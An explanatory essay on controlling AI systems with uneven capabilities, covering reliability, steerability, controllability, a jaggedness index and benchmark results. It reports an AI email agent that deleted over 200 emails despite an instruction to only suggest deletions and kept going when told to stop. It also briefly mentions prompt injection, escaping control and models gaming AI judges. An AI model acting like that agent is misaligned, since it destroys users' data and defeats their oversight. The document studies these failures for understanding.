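# Controlling and Steering AI Systems with Uneven Capabilities

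## What it means to direct a capable but uneven AI system

Directing an AI system means getting it to do what people intend, and stopping or correcting it when it does something else. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about a hundred experts, describes systems that match specialists on graduate-level science questions yet fail at some basic tasks. It calls this unevenness "jagged", and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical index of it.

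Before people can rely on an AI system for a task, it must do the task consistently in everyday use as well as in demonstrations. It must also produce what they asked for, and someone must be able to stop it when it goes wrong. Capability guarantees none of this, partly because of how developers build these systems.

### From text prediction to a product

A language model is a neural network, which in practice means a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that, at each point, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective in its standard form. Over the whole training text, the procedure tries to make this sum as large as possible:

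$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. To keep the loss small on text about law, chemistry and football, a network needs a lot of information about those subjects. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this first stage, which developers call pre-training.

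*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a freshly pre-trained model continues text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, which includes no term for a user, but in these examples a good response always follows the instruction.

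Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. For matters of judgement such as tone or helpfulness, people rank answers, and a second network learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. For arithmetic, or for code that comes with tests, a computer can check the answer, and the result serves as the reward. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference for such checks wherever a task has an objective test, with a learned reward network as the fallback elsewhere.

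An AI model's obedience to instructions is a trained tendency. It is stored in the same weights as everything the model learned in pre-training, and there is no separate component where an engineer could look up the rule "do what the user asked". In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk on AI policy, Toner (2025) repeats a common phrase among researchers, that AI systems are "grown, not built". Engineers can test the resulting system, but they do not understand it part by part as they do a smartphone.

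People seldom use an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The model receives a prompt, which contains the user's message and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that runs the product. Tools let the model's output trigger a web search, run a program or send an email. Code called scaffolding connects these parts. It passes the model's text to a tool, feeds the result back and calls the model again for the next step.

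Each of these layers changes behaviour without changing the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the version for general access has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology that the version for vetted partners lacks. In a document accompanying the release, Anthropic also admitted that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the system prompt of its chat product, and left fixing the model itself to later training. "The AI can do this" may therefore be true of a model and false of a product, or the other way round. Morris and colleagues measure the model alone, but note that calculators and search engines could substantially alter its performance.

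### Four properties that come apart

Capability is the best a system can do on a given kind of task under good conditions. A single correct proof shows that the system can produce one, even if all its other attempts failed.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated, either unchanged or with a small difference such as a reworded request or a tool that times out. The basic test in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is whether several runs of the same task give the same outcome by a similar route. Consistency is not enough, since a system that fails every time is also consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one of them a simulation of airline customer service, and ran every task five times. They set the models' deliberate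 randomness to zero where the provider allowed it. Systems that could solve a task still often failed when it was repeated. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability only a little, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. These results show that a gap between accuracy and reliability exists, but two benchmarks, each run with one piece of scaffolding, are a narrow base for estimating how wide it is in general.

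Steerability is how well a model moves its output towards what a person asked for without changing anything else. For example, someone who asks for a text in simpler words may not want it to become chattier too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports severe side effects in every model it covers.

Users can easily mistake poor steerability for poor capability, because both give them the wrong output. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by showing people a picture made by an image model and giving them five attempts to get the same model to make it again. Because the model had already produced the picture, any shortfall was due to steering. Across ten image models and 554 target pictures, other people judged the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. Practice helped little, with the fifth attempt closer to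 the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Poor descriptions don't fully explain the failures, since in 54% of cases raters thought a user's first prompt fitted the target better than it fitted the image the model returned.

The same paper sets out the accounting behind the experiment. Let $r$ be a score for how well an output suits the user. Then

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \left(r^*_X - r^*_S\right) + \left(r^*_S - r(h)\right)$$

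where $r^*_X$ is the score of the best conceivable output, $r^*_S$ the score of the best output that the model can produce, and $r(h)$ the score of what the user actually obtains. If those are 10, 9 and 5, the user is five points short of the ideal. Capability accounts for one of the five points and steering for the other four, so a better image generator with the same text box would help this user very little.

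Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with five language models and newspaper headlines, and raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. Participants could not use the target headline's own words in their prompts, which made the task harder than ordinary use. The models are also old now, and newer ones may well score better, but the distinction does not depend on the scores.

Controllability is whether people can reliably get the behaviour they intend from a system, and can stop or correct it when they don't. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. Under *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international specification from ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it shows its state to its controller and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) takes the wider view,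 in which control includes the capacity to direct and oversee a system as well as to intervene and override. The wider sense suits language models better, because being able to stop a model prevents some harm but doesn't produce useful work if nobody can direct it.

A case from February 2026 shows that a capable AI system can still be hard to control. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had been trying out OpenClaw, an AI program that can manage email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Her attempts to stop it remotely failed, as OECD's *Meta AI Director's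 Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Yue's explanation, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, is that the program lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long history to fit what the model can process at once.

The story rests on Yue's own account. If it is accurate, the first of the two ISO/IEC conditions held, because she could watch the emails disappear, but the second did not. The lost instruction could be classed as a failure of steerability, or of reliability on a longer job. The failure of control came afterwards, when Yue knew exactly what was going wrong and told the program to stop, but it carried on.

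### Tools, agents and oversight

A tool AI computes and presents information, and leaves people to choose and act. An agent chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal, which is close to the definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Oversight is the work people do to understand and check a system's behaviour and, when necessary, override or stop the system.

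The same model can serve as a tool or as an agent, depending on what the surrounding software lets it do. Yue's instruction in effect asked an agent to behave like a tool, but the software still let it delete. The limit on deleting existed only in the prompt, so it disappeared when the instruction was lost. If the software had offered no delete function, losing the instruction would have done her no harm. People disagree about whether this makes tools the safer design for much more powerful systems.

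Oversight also has a legal meaning. Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) summarises it, requires that the responsible person be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. The person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to interrupt the system. Some actions can't be undone by an interruption. The handbook gives the example of a sent message, which no control on the user's own machine can take back, and recommends requiring a person's approval before such actions instead of watching for trouble afterwards.

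### An assistant at a hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, researchers use an AI assistant to write statistical code, summarise papers on clinical trials, and read scanned patient charts. A careful specialist would accept its first attempt 97% of the time for code, 90% for summaries, and only 60% for charts. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

So in a hundred jobs of each kind, the hospital gets 3 faulty programs, 10 faulty summaries and 40 misread charts. One job can also depend on the results of another. A study of a blood-pressure drug might begin with readings from the charts, and if those were misread, even flawless code will produce a wrong result without any error message.

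The 90% average could mean that the assistant always fails on the same tenth of the papers, perhaps those with unusual trial designs, or that it can summarise any paper but fails at random one time in ten. An average cannot distinguish these cases, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but they call for different precautions. If the failures always occur on the same kinds of papers, staff can learn which ones to read themselves. If the failures are random, a second run will often disagree with a faulty first one, but staff cannot safely leave any paper unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues also note that a system with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant whose work someone reviews, but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

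A hospital deciding how far to trust this assistant would first want to know what it can do and why its three scores are so far apart. It would then want to know whether the assistant does the job every time, and whether the analysis it delivers is the one the researcher asked for. It would also need to ask whether the assistant has aims of its own, a question that matters more as systems take on longer jobs with wider permissions. Finally, it would need a way for people to check the work, especially when the assistant is a better statistician than the person checking it.

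## Where uneven capability comes from and how it is measured

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that AI systems could far surpass people at some demanding tasks but struggle with perception, which people find effortless. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. The frontier is the line between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people fall on both sides of it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to The Indian Express. He contrasted AI with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.

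Human abilities go together, so people can guess one from another. A programmer who can reorganise 100,000 lines of code surely also knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) describes leading models that can do such programming but may recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away.

### Why some abilities run ahead of others

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, and Karpathy both put verification at or near the start of their explanations of uneven capability. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), reinforcement learning works well when the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts quickly, and an automated process can score them. A programming exercise meets all three conditions. The computer restores the original files, the model writes another version, and the tests pass or fail within seconds, and this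 can be repeated thousands of times. Toner's contrasting example is planning children's summer camps, which involves comparing the camps' lengths and reviews and considering which ones the children's friends will attend. This doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to see how a program could score the plan, and a family can try only one plan per summer.

Tests can check some work only partly, and training on them rewards only what they measure. Karpathy tried to get models to reduce a small program for training language models to its simplest form, but they couldn't. He suspects that their training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Bloated code can also pass the tests. Capability is therefore uneven even within programming, one of the fields where AI is strongest.

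Developers also choose what to train on. Karpathy notes that many easily checked tasks never enter the training mix because nobody expects to make money from them. By contrast, OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes largely to chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress.

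A more recent case comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games without instructions. The previous record was 7.8%. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles. That is plausible, but the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, and the ARC-AGI-3 team attributed the higher score to better reasoning.

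The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces uneven capability to how language models learn. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that people learn by acting on the world with their bodies and by seeking out information, while a language model learns mostly by predicting text. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with additions of this kind. Those models are old now, and Mitchell's point about seeking information has lost some force because the best models now explore unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people do. But a game on a screen doesn't test her point about bodies, and the internet holds comparatively little information about what happens in the physical world.

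Toner adds three causes that come mostly from the work and its setting. One is whether the necessary information fits into text. A codebase is already text, so a programmer can paste it into a model. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone. Someone might build an AI system that could do this for Georgetown, but Toner expects they would have to start again for the next university.

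Another factor is whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. A scientist who uses AI to analyse data has no opponent. A company that gives the public access to an AI agent has to expect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, and an army has to expect more serious attacks. A model may be equally good at the underlying task in all three settings but safe to use only in the laboratory.

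Many people now define general AI as AI that can do any cognitive task, meaning roughly any task a person could do remotely. Toner points out that this definition leaves out a great deal of physical work, and that the boundary between cognitive and physical work is blurry. Machines can already mix and test some new materials automatically, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work and builds different ones. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, which would make the advice "cognitive", but the colleague would be drawing on decades of tinkering by hand.

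Opponents, physical work and missing context would make AI more useful for some tasks than others even if the model were equally good at everything. Several causes probably combine to make the hypothetical hospital's assistant better at writing statistical code than at reading scanned charts. Code is text, a computer can test it, and developers train models heavily on it. Scanned charts contain handwriting and local abbreviations, hospitals keep them private, and checking a reading requires someone who knows the patient or the ward.

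### A number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure uneven capability. The evaluator first chooses a list of tasks, which can cover cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, or practical skills. Psychologists distinguish ten to twenty broad kinds of cognitive ability, and one European catalogue lists about 14,000 practical skills. The list can also be based on what people use AI for, although that changes as the economy does.

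The next step is to choose a human population to compare the model against, either ordinary adults or experts. No individual is equally good at everything, so the method uses the average of a group. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern counts as smooth.

For each task $i$, the evaluator then works out how far the model's score $x_i$ lies from the human average $\mu_i$, measured in human standard deviations $\sigma_i$. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another on the task. The result is a z-score, and the method clips it so that it can't go above a limit $C$ or below $-C$:

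$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Morris and colleagues suggest $C = 3$, which about one person in a thousand would exceed if human scores follow a bell curve. The clipped scores, listed task by task, form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ is their standard deviation, where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}'$ the average of the clipped scores:

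$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

If the gap between a model and people has the same size and direction on every task, $J$ is 0. The index therefore measures how much the model's standing relative to people varies across tasks, not how good the model is.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

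| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, roughly the top 3% of the contestants. In visual reasoning its z-score is −1.02, about the bottom 16% of people. With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the z-scores, which is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.5, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better on both tests, and it is less uneven because it gained more in visual reasoning, where the older one was weak.

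Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and they don't support much more than that, because two tests can't show how a model does at writing, planning or anything else they don't cover. The index can also change a great deal with the choice of tests, even when the model stays the same. Suppose an evaluator used nine mathematics tests and one visual test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored 1.99 on each of the nine and −1.02 on the other. $J$ would fall from 1.5 to 0.90, about the same improvement as a new generation of the model brought.

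The baseline matters just as much. The example compares the models with mathematics contestants on one test and with a much less selected group on the other. Average adults would solve very few AIME problems. Suppose they solved one on average, with a standard deviation of one (both figures are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 12.2 standard deviations above them, and without clipping $J$ would be 6.6, almost entirely because of the mathematics score. Clipping that score to 3 reduces $J$ to 2.0. Clipping also keeps the index finite on tasks that no human can do, where the standard deviation is zero because everyone scores zero.

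However, clipping can hide large differences in capability. It doesn't affect the published example, where no score reaches the limit. But a system that exceeded 3 on every task would have a $J$ of 0 and count as perfectly smooth, even if it was slightly better than human experts at law and far better than them at finding security flaws. As models improve, more of their scores will reach the limit, and the index will become less informative about the peaks that worry people most.

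The tests' maximum scores also affect $J$. A model with perfect marks on both tests in the example would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a $J$ of 0.47, even though it made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics and plenty in visual reasoning, so any much better successor was likely to look smoother. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so this pair of tests can measure little further improvement.

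A peak may also be partly an illusion. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, presumably because the training data included the earlier problems or very similar ones. She also describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler.

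### How uneven frontier systems are in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress, but the best agent still fell short of a professional on most of these ordinary projects in the same month that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

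ARC-AGI-3 looks like the opposite case, a weakness that has disappeared. Each of its 135 environments is a small turn-based game, and the player must work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. People with no preparation solved all of them. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, ran it with different surrounding software.

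ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the version before GPT-6.2, explains the difference between the standard and adapted setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and up to 99.9% with the adapted version, which was also cheaper to run. Moving to GPT-6.2 added less than eight points on the standard setup, while changing the software added about thirty.

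The lower figure is also easy to misread because the score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the rules at launch, the score for each level was (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, where the human was the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needed ten times as many actions as this player got 1% for that level. A system that finished every level but used about 19% more actions would score roughly 70%, so GPT-6.2 Astra may well have solved far more than 70% of the games.

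If capability means the best a system can do under good conditions, the higher of the two results, 100%, is the model's capability. But good software is not enough to bring a weak model to that score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 7.8% to only 38.3% when the company let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

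The software can also contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, used special software that people had written for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, therefore rejects software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. This rule seems sensible, and the adapted setup for Astra appears to satisfy it.

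The standard setup remains useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even larger gap between setups than Astra, scoring 49.8% on the standard one and 97.5% on an adapted one. A model has no single score on a long interactive task, because the result also depends on the software that stores what happened on the previous move. A hospital that wants to know how well an assistant will work has to test it with the software its staff will use.

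### Whether the unevenness will last

Many people expect the gaps to close by themselves. Their main argument is that AI will soon do AI research, and will then study whatever it is bad at, find out how to train the weakness away, and repeat this until none are left. Toner says they may be right. Morris and colleagues think unevenness will probably last, but they also allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its deficits.

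Toner argues that the causes of unevenness will not go away soon. Business strategy will still take years to show results, and offices will still run on knowledge that nobody has written down. She does not conclude that progress will be slow, and she accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. She objects that people extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will eventually be the same throughout, but for a long time the box is full of swirling hot and cold patches that affect anything inside it.

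In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence.

The recent results fit parts of each view. The weakness on ARC-AGI-3 vanished within eight months, which is reason to doubt that a particular failure proves a lasting limit. But as ARC Prize stresses, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, so a computer can score every attempt and they were always among the verifiable tasks. Scores also rose on the Remote Labor Index, and that result is harder to discount on these grounds because the quality of freelance work is partly a matter of judgement. The rise doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues,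 since the gap between verifiable tasks and other tasks can widen while performance on both improves.

The argument from automated research depends heavily on whether automated researchers could measure their own progress. In mathematics they could do so at once. In business strategy, faster research would not shorten the wait for a strategy's results, so they would need a substitute that gives a quick score. Karpathy thinks that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. The argument is strong if such judges are good, but if they are poor, models will learn to get high scores from them, and scores on open-ended work will rise faster than the work improves.

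Whether AI capabilities stay uneven also affects how much people remain involved. Toner expects combinations of people and AI to stay useful as long as people can make up for the AI's weaknesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may pose less risk of escaping human control, because it lacks the breadth to carry out complex plans without help. They also warn of a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill but no common sense. Filling the gaps would make a system more useful but remove one reason it needs people.

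## Why a capable system does not succeed every time

The assistant at the hypothetical hospital produces an acceptable summary 90% of the time. Its failures could be random, with a one-in-ten chance of error on every paper, or systematic, with the assistant failing on the same tenth of the papers every time.

Staff can tell random failures from systematic ones by asking for eight summaries of the same paper. If the failures are random and independent of one another, the chance of eight acceptable summaries is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If they are systematic, the chance is 0.90, because the result depends only on whether the assistant can handle this paper. Summarising eight different papers once each would not separate the two, since the chance of eight successes would be about 0.43 either way. Rabanser and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for AI agents have this weakness because they report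 one score from one run.

Repeating a task can correct random failures, but not systematic ones. Suppose the staff only want to know whether a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure, and they take the majority answer from several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is right 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99%. If the system instead fails every time on one paper in ten, the majority is right 90% of the time however often they ask, and all the attempts on that one paper agree on the wrong answer.

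Voting can even make the assistant less accurate. If an ambiguous table makes it wrong about one paper 60% of the time, a majority vote among five attempts lowers its chance of being right from 40% to 32%. Voting also requires comparing the answers, which is hard when each one is a page of prose rather than a yes or no.

AI systems fail at some tasks every time and at others only sometimes. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

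Some of the randomness is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random from those the model rates as likely. Developers can often switch this off, but runs still differ. One reason is that computers round numbers, and the rounding can change with how many other requests a server is handling. One different token early in a job can lead to a different plan.

### Measures of reliability

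A strict measure of reliability is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all $k$ runs succeed. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, so it comes close to measuring capability.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate outcome consistency. If there are $T$ tasks, and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

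A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The two versions of the hospital's assistant have the same accuracy but differ on everything else:

| Measure | Random failures | Systematic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success in all of eight runs | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Success in at least one of eight runs | above 0.99 | 0.90 |
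| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

An agent's robustness is the share of its accuracy that it keeps when something changes. If it completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after someone rewords them, its robustness to rewording is 60/80, or 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the same ratio for tool failures, such as a search timing out, and for format changes, such as a database starting to write dates differently.

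Failures do less damage if the agent gives some warning of them. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. An assistant that was right 90% of the time and stated 90% confidence in every summary would be perfectly calibrated, but staff would not know which tenth to check. They also need discrimination, meaning that the assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that guesses confidently when it doesn't know the answer has poor calibration and poor discrimination. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this from 1 so that higher is better. The assistant with 90% confidence in everything would score 0.91, even though its stated confidence doesn't help staff find the errors.

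Failures also differ in severity. Deleting a patient record is worse than formatting a summary badly. In the same framework, an AI judge reads the record of each run and rates the severity of any broken rule as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If four runs in a hundred break a rule, with an average severity of 0.5, the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. An agent that did something disastrous (severity 1) once in every fifty runs would get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

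### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of their benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other is the airline simulation, τ-bench. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They repeated every task, tried five rewordings of each, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

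Reliability rose much less than accuracy, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Repeated runs still often had different outcomes. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some could still perform worse when a request was reworded.

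The comparison between accuracy and reliability needs some care because the overall reliability score combines several measures. Outcome consistency, which is whether repeated runs agree on success or failure, makes up only a ninth of the score. Another two ninths measure robustness to broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum, so the total was bound to rise slowly. The result for outcome consistency is stronger evidence because it stayed low despite having plenty of room to improve.

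Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They argue that greater capability may still not solve inconsistency, because agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and people keep devising harder ones. They tested no agents released after mid-2026, so their figures don't show how consistent the latest ones are.

### Why dependable success means shorter tasks

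*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method of measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the time an agent takes. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

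The horizon at 80% success is much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $b$ the steepness of the curve. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that $b$ is about 0.58, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. At 4 hours 49 minutes the odds are even. At half that length they are 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and it takes almost three and a half halvings to reach 4 to 1, which is 80%. With a steepness of 2, one halving would be enough.

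The curve is shallow because a task's length poorly predicts whether an agent will succeed. Capability is uneven, so an agent fails at some short tasks and solves some long ones, and random failures on tasks within its ability flatten the curve further. If the same curve extended to very short tasks, the 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about seven seconds. This extrapolation may be far off, but it helps explain why METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

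Time horizons have since grown a great deal. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that this improvement is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every four months, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. The update also covers work that requires judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

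The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

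Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The commentator Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, agents had reached 80% success on four-hour tasks by early 2026.

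Some of this gap comes from how long the tasks took people. METR's testers come to each task without background, and an employee who knew the project would be faster, perhaps up to ten times faster. That would not quite close the gap, even if Naam's estimates are right. The tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that software scores every task and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. An agent that can try again after an error will look more dependable on such tasks than in a job where the first error does damage.

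### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this with a standard statistical method that splits error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much results scatter around their own average. Suppose a chart records a blood pressure of 120. If the assistant reads 130 every time, the average squared error is 100, and all of it comes from bias. If it reads 110 half the time and 130 the other half, the average squared error is still 100, but all of it comes from variance, because the average reading is correct.

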